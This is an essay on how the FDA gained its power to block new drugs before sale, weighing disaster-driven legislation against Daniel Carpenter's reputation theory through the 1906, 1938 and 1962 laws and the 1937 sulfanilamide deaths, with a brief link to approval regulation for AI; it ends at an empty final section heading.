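# Reputation or disaster: where the FDA's power over new drugs came from, and what it suggests for AI testing bodies

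## What is the FDA's power over new drugs, and why is its origin disputed?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the federal agency that regulates medicines in the United States, along with most foods, medical devices and cosmetics. Its strongest power is over new drugs. A company may not sell a new prescription drug in the country until the FDA has declared it safe and effective for its intended use. This power to keep a product off the market until the agency approves it is called gatekeeping power.

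The FDA began as the Bureau of Chemistry, an office in the Department of Agriculture. A 1906 law gave the bureau the job of policing food and drugs, and it became the FDA in 1930. For its first three decades, the agency had no power to decide which drugs could be sold. Congress gave it that power in two steps, in 1938 and 1962, each time shortly after a drug disaster. Popular histories usually treat the disasters as the cause. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, thinks the agency's good reputation mattered more, and part of the disagreement depends on what one means by the agency's "power".

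### Seizure after sale, veto before it

Most agencies that regulate products act on things people can already buy, by seizing stock, fining the maker or ordering a factory to change its practices. Carpenter (2007) points out that very few can stop a product from entering the market, in the draft introduction to *Reputation and Power*, his history of the FDA.

The FDA started out with ordinary regulatory powers over drugs. The *Federal Food and Drugs Act of 1906* made it a misdemeanour to ship an adulterated or misbranded drug between states. The government had to prove its case one product at a time, and nobody had to file anything with it before selling a drug. Government chemists analysed a sample. If they found a violation, the Department of Agriculture notified the party that had supplied the sample, heard its side, and certified the facts to a federal district attorney, who went to court.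 In a seizure case, either side could demand a jury. The maximum fine for a first interstate offence was $200.

Under a 1912 amendment, the government had to prove that a seller who made false claims of a cure meant to defraud his customers, which in practice meant showing that he knew the product was worthless. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006), an article in the FDA's own magazine, describes a case the government lost under this rule. A former shirt salesman from Pittsburgh promoted Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed, as a treatment for diabetes. The government took him to court and produced the death certificates of diabetics who had taken it, but the jury found for the salesman.

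When an agency can veto a product before sale, the firm has to produce the evidence and pay for it. The product stays off the market while the two sides argue, so delay hurts the firm more than the agency. That alone gives a small staff considerable leverage. By Meadows's count, a little over 2,200 people worked in the FDA's drug centre in 2006, and they oversaw roughly 11,000 drugs already on the market, which they could not have tested themselves.

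The FDA's power to approve or reject a drug also gives it influence over the drug's label and manufacture. Since 1938, firms have had to submit specimens of their proposed labelling with the application, and officials judge the drug under the conditions of use that the label recommends. A drug may be safe at one dose and dangerous at another, or acceptable for a grave illness but too risky for a mild one. Officials therefore rule on the wording as well as the chemical, and a firm that wants to sell its drug has a strong reason to accept the wording they want. The application must also describe how and where the firm makes the drug, so officials review manufacturing too.

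The FDA has power over a drug years before anyone applies to sell it, because a firm usually needs an exemption to test the drug on patients. Shipping an unapproved new drug across state lines is illegal, yet the doctors who run a trial need supplies of it. In the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, the U.S. Congress allowed officials to make the exemption conditional on reports of animal tests before any human took the drug, signed agreements from the investigators, and records that officials could later use to evaluate the drug. The firm also had to ensure that investigators obtained patients' consent, with some exceptions.

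Firms also try to guess what the reviewers will want, because they pay for expensive trials before the FDA makes its decision. A former FDA employee who reviewed Carpenter's book for Asterisk retells the story of Genentech, then a young biotechnology company, which in 1982 did not ask the agency whether it would accept the outcomes its study measured. The FDA rejected the product, to the company's surprise. Drug companies came to put their "regulatory affairs" departments near the centre of the business. The agency now routinely meets firms to tell them what evidence it expects, which makes surprises rarer and lets it influence the design of the research even earlier.

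Carpenter adds that the effect extends abroad. The United States is the world's largest drug market and, when he wrote, was the only major economy without explicit price controls on drugs or national health insurance. A company in Switzerland or India that wants to earn its money back will therefore plan its trials with the FDA in mind. Carpenter also acknowledges that the FDA's veto power can hurt patients, because some take bad drugs that the agency approved and others die waiting for good ones.

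### The three laws

Three statutes mark the change from seizure to veto.

| Law | What the agency could do about a drug | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Food and Drugs Act, 1906 | Ask the courts to seize adulterated or misbranded drugs and punish the sellers | Action after sale |
| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 | Block a new drug without adequate proof of safety, if it acted before a deadline | Premarket notification |
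| Drug Amendments, 1962 | Keep a new drug off sale until it approved the firm's evidence of safety and effectiveness | Premarket approval |

Under premarket notification, a firm must file with the agency before selling a drug and may sell it unless the agency objects in time. Under premarket approval, the firm may not sell the drug until the agency approves it. Many accounts confuse the two. *Part II* of the FDA's official history, which covers the 1938 Act, credits the Act with "pre-market approval of all new drugs", and Carpenter himself has used the phrase loosely in interviews.

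The 1938 Act gave the FDA a more modest power. A firm could not sell a new drug until its application became "effective", but this happened automatically on the 60th day after filing unless officials acted. They could postpone that date to the 180th day at the latest. To stop the drug for good, they had to give the firm notice and the chance of a hearing, then issue an order refusing the application before it took effect. Meadows correctly writes that an application the agency had not acted on "automatically became approved".

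The rule was stronger than the word "notification" suggests, because officials could refuse an application that lacked enough information to decide whether the drug was safe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept thalidomide off the American market while this older rule was in force.

Under the 1938 rule, a new drug could eventually go on sale if officials did not act on its application. In 1962 Congress required that the drug be approved first. Officials had 180 days to approve an application or offer the firm a hearing, but the drug stayed off the market until it was approved, even if they missed that deadline. Congress also required "substantial evidence" that a drug would do what its label claimed, which it defined as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, so a firm could no longer sell a new drug that was safe but ineffective.

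The FDA gained its gatekeeping power in 1938 if gatekeeping means any power to stop a drug before sale, or in 1962 if it means a true veto. The two dates refer to different laws, and an explanation of one need not explain the other.

### Disaster or reputation

The disaster account holds that public outrage after a visible harm forced legislators to create the power. Its evidence is mostly timing. A bill to replace the 1906 law had been stuck in Congress since 1933. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide in a poisonous solvent, killing more than 100 people, and the bill became law the following June. In 1962 news spread that thalidomide had caused birth defects in thousands of babies abroad, and Congress passed the amendments that October. The FDA has largely told its own history this way. Its *Part II* says the outcry over the 1937 deaths "propelled the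 bill itself through Congress", and an FDA page for the public, *How did the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act come about?*, describes the deaths as the tipping point. Popular versions are blunter. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* says the agency's role in regulating new medicines was "born out of tragedy". *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), a study of the 1938 Act, says students of regulation commonly hold that new statutes follow crises, and traces this general idea back at least to the scholars Marver Bernstein and Anthony Downs. The idea appeals partly because it offers an alternative to capture theory, which holds that regulation mainly serves the industry it is supposed to control.

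The reputation account holds that an agency gains and keeps power mainly because its audiences already believe it is competent and protective. An audience is any group whose view of the agency affects its power, such as Congress, drug firms, scientists, the press or the public. In an article on public administration, Carpenter and Krause define an organisation's reputation as a set of beliefs about its capacities, intentions, history and mission, held across several such audiences. The publisher's description of Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* calls this reputation "the primary source" of the FDA's power. According to the Asterisk review, Carpenter disagrees with the many observers who have concluded from the close sequence of tragedy and legislation that "catastrophe itself is the mother of U.S. pharmaceutical policy". FDA officials had wanted authority over new drugs for some time before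 the 1937 deaths. Carpenter argues that they and their allies in Congress shaped how the public understood each crisis, and that the agency's competent handling of both helped persuade legislators to trust it with more power.

Carpenter himself credits both disaster and reputation. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *The Life and Times of the FDA*, he said the sulfanilamide tragedy "led to it most", meaning the power the FDA gained in 1938, but that "you need both" a sense of crisis and an agency that people already trust. The FDA's own writers sometimes credit the agency too. Clarke's *50 Years Ago*, an anniversary piece for the FDA's drug centre, suggests that the 1962 legislation might never have been proposed without the persistence of Kelsey, an FDA official, and the efforts of two congressmen. That is too generous, since Senator Estes Kefauver had already been holding hearings on drug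 costs and drug evidence for years. Not every reader of Carpenter's book accepts it as an explanation. *Drug Kingpin*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, judges it superb history in many respects but less useful as an insight into "what makes regulators tick".

### What the law permits and what the agency can do

The two accounts are often about different things, because "the FDA's power" can mean either statutory authority, which is what the law permits the agency to do, or effective power, which is what it can in practice get firms, doctors, courts and legislators to accept. The two can differ considerably. The acts of 1938 and 1962, for instance, give the decision on a new drug to "the Secretary", the politician who heads the FDA's parent department, but by custom the Secretary leaves it to the agency's scientists. In 2011 the Secretary of Health and Human Services, Kathleen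 Sebelius, broke the custom and blocked the FDA from letting girls under 17 buy the Plan B contraceptive pill without a prescription. Carpenter told WNYC Studios that nothing about this was technically illegal. People were surprised because they had come to think of the decision as the FDA's own.

Companies almost everywhere test drugs in three phases. They first give the drug to healthy volunteers to look for immediate harm, then to patients with the disease, and finally run a large randomised trial against a placebo or the best existing treatment. The new-drug sections of the 1962 amendments call for well-controlled investigations and let the Secretary set conditions on testing, but they do not mention phases, which the FDA wrote into its own rules. According to the former employee in Asterisk, the way the agency interpreted and used its new authority transformed the industry more than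 the legislation itself did.

Thalidomide may well explain why Congress passed a drug law in October 1962 rather than later, but it does not explain why companies and foreign regulators came to organise research around categories that FDA officials had drawn up. The agency's reputation is at least a plausible explanation for that. The disaster account of the statute is therefore compatible with the reputation account of what followed.

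The two accounts do disagree about what shaped the content of the statutes. The FDA's *Part II* claims that the outcry of 1937 "reshaped the drug provisions" as well as hurrying the bill along. Carpenter gives much of the credit for those provisions to officials who had known for years what they wanted and had become credible enough to get it. The record of drafts, dates and who asked for what can help settle the question.

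The dispute matters outside medicine because *Certified Safe* (2024) and other proposals would extend approval regulation to the most capable AI models. Under approval regulation, a firm must test its product, and the regulator uses the results to permit or refuse its release. Governments already have AI testing bodies, which evaluate models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. The people who design these bodies must decide how much early effort to put into earning a reputation and how much into having legislation ready for when something goes wrong.

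## How could a government agency's reputation give it power?

Besides the statutory powers that courts enforce, an agency can gain power from its reputation, because it can do very little alone. Congress has to pass the bills it wants and fund its staff, judges have to uphold its decisions, and firms choose whether to comply or fight. All of them go along more readily with an agency they believe to be competent and honest. Attacking such an agency in public is also riskier for them.

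Carpenter argues that American drug regulation went well for decades, and his theory is partly an explanation of why regulation ever works. *Regulating by Repute*, a law-review essay on his history of the FDA, lists the usual reasons to expect regulation to fail: officials may be corrupt, a government agency has no competitors to keep it sharp, and legal procedure can slow it to a halt.

### What a reputation consists of

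Carpenter and Krause's *Reputation and Public Administration* (2012) defines an agency's reputation as a set of beliefs about its capacities, intentions, history and mission. These are what people think the agency can do (such as detect a poison in a medicine), whose side they think it is on, what they remember of its past conduct, and what they think it is for. A reputation can therefore be better or worse than the agency deserves.

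Carpenter distinguishes four kinds of reputation. A performance reputation concerns whether the agency gets its job done, and a moral reputation concerns whether it is honest and protects the people who depend on it. A technical reputation concerns the knowledge and skill of its staff, and a procedural reputation concerns whether it follows the proper rules when making decisions. An agency can do well on one and badly on another. For example, FDA scientists might assess a drug expertly but take so long that patients die in the meantime, or reach the right answer while denying the firm a fair hearing.

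In the 1980s, cancer and AIDS patients demanded faster access to experimental drugs. Carpenter, quoted in Asterisk's *Reputation (FDA's Version)*, writes that these crises threatened the FDA's moral reputation, and that this changed its behaviour far more than criticism of the "drug lag", the tendency of new medicines to reach Europe before the United States.

According to the Asterisk reviewer's summary, the public admired the FDA, Congress respected it, drug companies feared it and scientists broadly accepted it. Fear helps a regulator because a company that expects to get caught will obey rules that officials rarely have time to enforce. Carpenter describes a second, fierce image of the FDA as the "cop" of the health care system, which officials often project to companies and doctors.

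Most voters know little about the agency's work. In Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), Carpenter said that the public finds the agency's reputation compelling because people believe it has kept them safe and generally "gets it right". Politicians, companies and doctors have invoked the FDA's image as a protector when arguing for policies they wanted, and Carpenter thinks this helps sustain that image.

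### Agencies that get their way

Carpenter worked out the link between reputation and power before he published his history of the FDA. *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Carpenter, 2001) compares three federal departments (Agriculture, the Post Office and the Interior) between 1862 and 1928 to explain bureaucratic autonomy. Officials are autonomous in his sense when they act on their own wishes and politicians and interest groups defer to them despite preferring something else.

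Autonomy is more than discretion, which is the freedom a statute leaves officials to decide matters for themselves. Congress grants discretion when it sets up an agency and decides how much to give. An autonomous agency can change what Congress wants in the first place. Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon, in *Defining, Mapping, and Measuring Bureaucratic Autonomy*, set out three conditions that Carpenter considers necessary:

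- The agency's aims are its own, and differ from those of any party, industry or other interest.
- It has abilities that no other body has, and can use them to carry out its plans.
- It has legitimacy, meaning that a diverse network of citizens and political leaders believes in those abilities and supports its programmes.

An agency needs diverse support because, if it relies on one group, it may become independent of politicians but end up serving that group. Its abilities also have to be unusual, since politicians need not defer to it if they can easily get the same service elsewhere.

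Carpenter's opening example is Gifford Pinchot, the chief forester in the Department of Agriculture, who wanted his bureau to take over the national forests from the Department of the Interior. Joseph Cannon, a powerful Republican in the House of Representatives, denounced the plan and called the bureau a "cheat and a fraud". Pinchot publicised the bureau's work and assembled supporters who had little else in common, including western ranchers, the Sierra Club and women's clubs. Two years later, in 1905, Congress approved the transfer, although Cannon was now Speaker. Pinchot then charged loggers and ranchers fees that the act did not provide for.

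The Interior Department had far more statutory authority but much less effective power. It controlled vast public lands and paid billions of dollars in Civil War pensions, so people in every state benefited from its work. Yet Carpenter calls it perhaps the most politically feeble agency in American government before the New Deal. In 1902 Congress gave it more than $100 million to develop dry land in the West. About a decade later, after its Reclamation Service had squandered the money, Congress subjected all the service's projects to outside review.

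Carpenter rejects other explanations. Size does not explain Agriculture's success, because it was one of the smallest departments. Scientific prestige does not explain the pattern either, because postal officials had few scientific credentials and still won new programmes such as parcel post and savings banks. He concludes that only the growing belief in an agency's ability to solve problems accounts for the difference. That is a strong conclusion to draw from three departments. The Interior Department lacked both competence and esteem, so the comparison cannot show how much reputation adds beyond competence.

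### Harvey Wiley and the 1906 law

The same book covers the FDA's predecessor, the Bureau of Chemistry, under its chief, Harvey Wiley. From 1887 the bureau published studies of adulterated food, though it had almost no power over the companies that sold it. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2006) describes how the bureau built a reputation for this work while bills for a national law kept failing. One passed the Senate in 1892 but died in the House, where cottonseed oil producers blocked it because it threatened the trade in lard mixed with their oil. Makers of two rival kinds of baking powder each fought any wording that might favour the other. Blended-whiskey makers and the patent-medicine trade also opposed a national law.

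Wiley spent these years winning over people outside the Department of Agriculture. He tested preservatives on department employees, who became famous as the "poison squad". He also lectured to women's clubs and sent Congress large amounts of data. By 1905, according to Carpenter, he was a household name. More than a hundred organisations backed his bill, including the American Medical Association, the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, farmers' groups and the National Board of Trade. Carpenter calls this bureaucratic entrepreneurship, meaning officials' own work to obtain new powers by drafting, persuading, publicising and building alliances. He also credits Wiley and his associates with writing the 1906 act, which broke with nineteenth-century practice.

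Journalists also deserve some of the credit. In the autumn of 1905, Samuel Hopkins Adams published a series in *Collier's* magazine about the alcohol and opiates in patent medicines. Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle*, a novel about filthy conditions in Chicago's meat-packing plants, came out as a book the following year.

Law and Libecap tried to measure the effect of these exposés by comparing two Senate votes on similar bills. In their data, 32 per cent of senators voted to take up a food and drug bill in 1903, and 71 per cent voted for the bill that became law in 1906. They estimated that in 1903, senators from states with a large patent-medicine industry and senators from states that made blended whiskey were less likely to vote yes. In 1906 neither effect was statistically detectable, but senators were more likely to vote yes if the temperance union collected more dues per head in their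 state. Dues had made no reliable difference in 1903.

This fits the idea that the exposés broke the deadlock, but two votes are not enough to prove it. The 1903 vote was only on whether to consider a bill, and other things changed between the votes, including Wiley's fame. Wiley also helped the journalists. His bureau supplied campaigners with chemical analyses of patent medicines, and he formed a close relationship with Adams while Adams was gathering material for his articles.

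No mass poisoning came before the law. Law and Libecap find little evidence that manufactured food was killing many people, and scientists at the time disagreed about whether the common preservatives were harmful. A scandal can apparently have some of the effects that the disaster account attributes to deaths.

Wiley's reputation did less for him after 1906. Carpenter stresses that the coalition kept defending the bureau and defeated attempts to restrict its work. Law and Libecap stress how little the bureau could do, because it was small, short of money and often unable to win in court, especially after Congress required proof of fraud in 1912. It relied instead on offering companies benefits such as certificates of quality and technical advice. Patent-medicine makers, whose products had stirred up much of the support for the law, largely escaped control. Some scholars also accuse Wiley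 of enforcing the law in favour of straight-whiskey makers, and he resigned amid controversy over his enforcement.

### From a good record to more power

The theory describes a loop, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Officials do something well, and people outside the agency notice.
2. Those people come to believe that the agency is competent and on their side.
3. They defer to it. Legislators ask it what a law should contain, judges hesitate to overrule it, and companies comply without a fight.
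4. Congress passes a statute the agency wanted, or leaves it wide discretion under an existing one.
5. The agency has more power, and therefore more chances to do something well.

Carpenter writes that "power supports the agency's reputation, and reputation feeds the power." He adds that reputation sometimes becomes a form of power itself, when companies, doctors and foreign regulators change their behaviour because of the agency's image.

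Wiley's bureau started at the beginning of the loop, since it could publish chemical analyses without any authority over companies. An agency can also start with a power Congress has already given it. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette that Frances Kelsey's refusal to let thalidomide onto the American market was "the most vivid event in building this reputation". Kelsey could refuse only because the 1938 Act let officials hold up a new drug. But a power is no use to an agency that lacks the capacity to use it. In 1913, Congress doubled the size of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railway regulator, so that it could value the railroads' property. Politicians expected the job to take ten years, but even crude estimates took twenty.

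The loop can break at any step. Good work may go unnoticed, especially at an agency that prevents harm, because nobody can point to the people it saved. Kelsey's decision became famous partly because thalidomide had injured thousands of children in Europe and Australia, where it was allowed. Even an admired agency may lose to organised opponents in Congress, as Wiley's did for years. A new law may also be too weak for officials to build a record on, which is roughly what happened with patent medicines after 1906.

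### What Carpenter claims

Carpenter's wording leaves room for causes of the FDA's power other than reputation, such as disasters. In the draft introduction to his history of the FDA, he writes that the agency has its power "in large measure" because of a reputation that inspires "praise and fear". The publisher calls reputation "the primary source", which is a little stronger but also allows for other causes. In his 2007 outline, Carpenter titled the chapter on the 1938 Act "Crisis and Reputation".

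When Carpenter says the FDA had more or less power, he is comparing it with itself at other times, with other agencies, and with what it "might have been, under plausibly and slightly different circumstances". The last comparison matters most for the dispute about disasters. On that reading, Congress might well have passed some drug law after 1937 whatever people thought of the FDA, but a less respected agency would have gained less power from it.

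Carpenter gives more weight to other causes in a later article, *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024). Carpenter and Ezell write that drug regulation depended heavily on advances in pharmacology, statistics and the study of clinical trials. They say these developments, "combined with particular regulatory crises", led to premarket review in the 1930s and to the 1962 amendments. They do not mention reputation in that passage, though their subject is whether the conditions for approval regulation exist for AI, which may explain the emphasis. Their point about science is still a good one, because officials cannot demand proof that a drug is safe until scientists know how to test it. This helps explain why a veto was feasible by the middle of the century, but not why Congress gave it to the FDA.

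Carpenter uses reputation to explain much more than the two statutes. According to Marginal Revolution's *Reputation and Power, a new theory of the FDA*, the book also covers why courts so often defer to the agency, why it has so much influence abroad, and why it matters how long a review division's director has been in the post. The Asterisk reviewer describes two types of power in the book besides gatekeeping. Directive power is the ability to give orders, such as telling a company to recall a drug. Conceptual power is the ability to define the terms that everyone else uses, such as the FDA's trial phases and what counts as evidence that a drug is "safe" or "effective".

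### Where the two accounts differ

Both accounts can explain why a law followed a disaster. They lead to different expectations about the details.

| Question | If the disaster account is right | If the reputation account is right |
|---|---|---|
| Which disasters lead to strong laws? | The most shocking ones, whatever people think of the agency | Those that occur where a trusted agency already wants new powers |
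| Who writes the text? | Legislators, in a hurry, to stop the same thing happening again | Officials and their allies, largely from earlier drafts |
| What happens after enactment? | The agency's power peaks with public anger and fades as people forget | Its power depends on its conduct, and can grow for decades without a new law |

The accounts also make different predictions about what happens when the agency is to blame. If outrage is enough to give an agency power, one that let a dangerous product through should gain as much as one that kept it out. If reputation matters, the agency that failed should gain less, or legislators should give the new powers to another body. The best evidence would therefore come from similar disasters in places where the regulators had very different reputations.

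Old drafts of a bill are weak evidence for either account, because both can explain them. If a bill sits in Congress for years and passes right after a disaster, supporters of the disaster account can say that nothing moved until people died, and supporters of the reputation account can say that officials had already written the text. The changes made to the bill after the disaster, and who asked for them, are more useful evidence.

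The history of the 1906 law partly supports both explanations. The sudden rise in support after the exposés looks like a response to public outrage. Wiley's part in the drafting looks like an effect of reputation, although Law and Libecap point out that producers and consumer groups also shaped the law. The years after enactment are harder for the reputation account to explain. Wiley was famous and widely supported, yet his bureau could not control the patent-medicine trade, so a good reputation evidently cannot make up for a law that is too hard to enforce.

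### Is reputation just inferred from power?

One objection is that the theory is circular. A historian sees Congress give an agency new powers, infers that legislators thought well of it, and then cites their good opinion as the cause. If the agency loses power instead, the historian can say that its reputation had slipped. Used this way, the theory fits any outcome, so it can't explain why one happened rather than another.

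Caughey and colleagues admire the 2001 book but have a related complaint. They worry that Carpenter's definition of autonomy mixes up autonomy itself with the things that help an agency become autonomous, such as a reputation for unique competence. They also repeat a warning from the political scientists Roderick Kiewiet and Mathew McCubbins. An agency that always does what Congress wants never gets punished, so from the outside it looks just like one that Congress doesn't dare to punish.

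The best way to show that an agency's power came from its reputation is to find evidence of the reputation that predates the power and does not depend on it. Historians can look at newspaper coverage, who joined an agency's coalition, and what its opponents said in private. Carpenter collected more than 50,000 pages of primary documents for his 2001 book, partly because he thought other scholars relied too much on laws, votes and presidential biographies. Pinchot's case answers fairly well the worry that politicians only gave agencies power when they already agreed with them. Cannon had opposed the forest transfer on the House floor, so its passage was plainly not what he wanted. Wiley's fame and coalition were also in place before the 1906 act gave his bureau new authority.

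The reply is harder to make for the FDA in 1962. Kelsey became famous in July, three months before the law passed, and she earned that fame by using a power the agency already had. Crediting the law to the FDA's reputation requires evidence of what legislators, scientists and journalists thought of the agency before that summer. For the 1938 Act, the evidence has to come from before the sulfanilamide deaths.

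## Did the 1937 sulfanilamide deaths create the FDA's power to review drugs before sale?

The FDA and its allies had been trying to replace the 1906 Act for more than four years when Elixir Sulfanilamide began killing people in the autumn of 1937. The bills they put before Congress are therefore good evidence of what officials wanted before the disaster. If one of those bills required the FDA to review new drugs before sale, the deaths only added votes in Congress for a power the agency had already designed. If none did, the deaths are much more likely to have created the power.

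*The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* is a detailed history of all the bills by Cavers, a law professor who helped draft the first one. He wrote it about five months after the law passed. He admits to being "a biased judge", and his bias favoured the FDA, whose officials he had worked with. That makes his account useful evidence wherever he gives those officials less credit than later writers do.

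### What officials asked for in 1933

In early 1933 Walter Campbell, the chief of the FDA, went to see Rexford Tugwell, the new Assistant Secretary of Agriculture and an adviser to President Franklin Roosevelt. Tugwell had sent back a routine letter about lead arsenate, an insecticide that left a poisonous residue on fruit. *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug* (Junod, 2018) describes how Campbell's explanation of the letter grew into a briefing on the 1906 Act's other faults. Campbell left with permission to draft a replacement. Cavers instead credits Tugwell, who knew people who had written exposés of consumer products and asked Campbell whether their complaints about the law were true.

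The best known of these exposés, *100,000,000 Guinea Pigs*, accused companies of trying out untested foods, drugs and cosmetics on the public. It went through thirteen reprints in six months, according to Gordon's *Encouraging a Broader Narrative of American Pure Food Legislation* (2015). Gordon takes the popularity of such books as a sign that people trusted neither companies nor government regulators to keep them safe. Sales are weak evidence of distrust, but her reading counts against the view that the FDA entered the 1930s with a commanding reputation.

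The FDA supplied most of the reform's content, whoever started it. From late March, Campbell, his deputy and the head of the agency's interstate enforcement worked on a draft with three of the department's lawyers and three outside advisers, including Cavers. Tugwell gave his views on major policy questions but wrote none of the draft, although opponents called it the Tugwell bill.

The group's task was to improve the law while keeping the existing system of enforcement after sale. Cavers thought a workable licensing system would protect consumers far better. But he also thought Congress would never have accepted one, and he doubted that the scientific and administrative problems could be solved yet.

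Under the 1906 Act, even a lethal drug was legal if it matched its stated strength and its label did not break the rules. The new bill, S. 1944, would have classed a drug as adulterated if it "is or may be dangerous to health" when people used it as the label directed. Officials could then have asked a court to condemn it, but a company would still have been free to sell a new drug without telling anybody.

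The drafters of S. 1944 knew how to control a product before sale, but they proposed nothing similar for drugs. The FDA already certified batches of coal-tar dyes for use in food, a practice it had developed without statutory authority. The bill would also have let the Secretary of Agriculture require permits from food producers when germs were contaminating a product such as crabmeat or oysters, because these foods reached customers too quickly for inspectors to catch the contamination.

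In the 1933 bill, officials asked for authority to act against dangerous drugs, old or new, but not for the power to review drugs before sale. They may have wanted that power and left it out because they thought they couldn't get it. Supporters of the reputation account rely on the claim that officials had long wanted authority over new drugs, but the bill fits that claim only loosely.

### Why the bills stalled

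Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician and former city health commissioner, introduced S. 1944 on 12 June 1933, and later admitted that he had not read all of it. Most of the witnesses at the hearings that December came from industry. They warned that the Secretary of Agriculture would become a "Czar" and that Americans would lose the right to treat themselves. A writer in *Good Housekeeping* suggested that people might need a prescription for aspirin, but conceded that the bill did not say so. Magazine publishers objected to official quality grades for food because these would weaken the brands that paid to advertise in their pages.

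A federal law barred the FDA from spending public money to influence members of Congress on a pending bill, but the agency could still show people how the old law worked. Officials put together an exhibit of products they could not stop, or could stop only with great difficulty, including worthless cures, deceptive packaging and dangerous cosmetics. A journalist named it the "Chamber of Horrors". Gordon writes that the FDA first meant the exhibit for members of Congress, then sent it round the country, including to the 1933 World's Fair in Chicago. Some manufacturers changed their practices to get their products removed from the exhibit, which is a small but clear case of effective power, since no law required them to change.

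The FDA also hired Ruth Lamb, a former advertising copywriter, to explain the defects of the 1906 Act to the public. Eleanor Roosevelt visited the exhibit, and Lamb wrote a book about it that helped win over women's organisations. Cavers calls these organisations the bill's most active public supporters and praises their work as persistent and effective. In 1937 fourteen national women's organisations wrote a detailed criticism of that year's version, which Copeland put on the record.

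Consumers' Research, a campaigning group whose founder co-wrote *100,000,000 Guinea Pigs*, was a likely ally but attacked the bill as too weak. It demanded that Copeland step down from the hearings because he gave health talks on a radio programme sponsored by a yeast company. When the bill's sponsors softened it in January 1934 (as S. 2000), the group's supporters called it "emasculated", and Cavers thinks many liberals then gave up on it.

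The opposition was also unusually well placed to influence Congress. Food, drug and cosmetic firms were mostly small or medium-sized and spread across the country, so every representative had some in his district. Fruit growers, retail druggists and newspaper publishers were affected too. But few opponents wanted to kill reform outright. They had spent heavily on advertising to earn the public's goodwill, and might have lost some of it by winning a crushing victory over a safety bill. They preferred a mild law that would make the issue go away. Cavers says there was seldom reason to doubt that Congress would pass something, and that the sponsors fought mainly to keep the important provisions in the bill.

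Two disputes hurt the bill most. One was over "multiple seizures", the FDA's practice of seizing a dangerous or fraudulent product in many places at once, which forced the maker to fight in many courts. Large makers of packaged medicines, including the Vick Chemical Company of North Carolina and the Missouri firm that made Listerine, wanted Congress to limit the practice. A senator from each of those states led the fight for limits on the Senate floor. In the spring of 1935 the Senate voted 44 to 29 for amendments that would have limited the FDA, for most patent medicines, to one seizure per product until it had won its case.

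The other dispute concerned advertising. The FDA could act against false claims on a label but not against the same claims on the radio. Junod describes Crazy Water Crystals, a laxative salt whose seller lost in court at least thirteen times and then made his claims on the radio instead. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which policed unfair competition, already had jurisdiction over advertising and was determined to keep it, but it could do little except order an advertiser to stop.

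The Senate passed the bill, by then called S. 5, in May 1935. The House did not pass its own version until June 1936, and the two houses disagreed over which agency should control advertising. At the last minute Copeland proposed that the FDA should control only advertising that affected health. Representative Sam McReynolds of Tennessee asked members whether they were going to "turn this over to Tugwell for enforcement". The House rejected the compromise by 190 votes to 70, and the bill died.

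That vote is among the best evidence of how Congress regarded the FDA before the deaths, and it is unflattering. But it is an imperfect measure, because it also reflected members' opinions of Tugwell, whom many detested, and of the FTC, several of whose commissioners were former colleagues. Sam Rayburn, the majority leader, said that in 23 years he had never seen anyone lobby as hard as the FTC had.

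The Senate passed a new S. 5 in March 1937 with no general debate. The House had not acted on it when the first bottles of the elixir shipped.

### The elixir and the recall

Sulfanilamide, the first sulfa drug, worked very well against streptococcal infections, and doctors had used it safely as a tablet or powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid form. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, and the company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance. Nobody tested the mixture on animals or looked up the solvent, although journals had already published evidence that diethylene glycol damaged the kidneys. In September Massengill sent out 633 shipments of the mixture.

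On 11 October doctors in Tulsa reported several deaths to the American Medical Association, which identified the poison in its laboratory and issued warnings through newspapers and radio. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), an article for the FDA's magazine, the FDA learned of the deaths on 14 October from a physician in New York. Massengill had already sent telegrams asking salesmen, druggists and doctors to return the product, but they didn't say that it could kill. The FDA made the company send stronger ones.

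Almost all of the FDA's 239 field inspectors and chemists then went looking for the rest. They checked order slips one by one, including 20,000 at a single business. They tracked down the company's 200 salesmen, one of whom talked only after Texas authorities jailed him. A doctor in South Carolina claimed that none of his patients had died. An inspector heard otherwise in town and found a bottle with the doctor's label on a dead man's grave, where the family had left it by custom. Officials eventually recovered 234 gallons and a pint of the 240 gallons Massengill had distributed.

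The remaining six gallons or so killed 105 people by the usual count, given in *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995). The Scientist divides them into 71 adults and 34 children. Junod gives 107 deaths, while Cavers, writing in 1938, gave at least 73 and perhaps more than 90. Junod also cites an estimate that more than 4,000 people might have died if they had drunk all of the elixir.

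The FDA was able to seize the drug only because of its name. An "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one did not, so the label was false. If Massengill had called it a "solution", officials would have had no legal ground to remove it. The company paid $26,000 for its labelling offences, the largest fine under the 1906 Act.

This was competent work, and it probably improved the FDA's standing, as Carpenter argues. But the American Medical Association found the poison and raised the alarm, state and local health officials joined the search, and many doctors and pharmacists helped.

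Campbell immediately complained in public that he had to proceed on a "technical and trivial charge of misbranding", and pointed to other drugs, such as dinitrophenol, that had killed or blinded people without bringing any change in the law. In the statement Ballentine quotes, he asked for an act requiring that medicines "shall be safe to use under the directions for use". S. 1944 had contained essentially that rule in 1933, and it was still in S. 5.

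Cavers concedes that the disaster could quite possibly have happened even if Congress had enacted any of the earlier bills. The FDA would have had a proper reason to seize the elixir and would not have had to rely on a lucky one, but Massengill could still have shipped it untested.

### Where the new-drug rule came from

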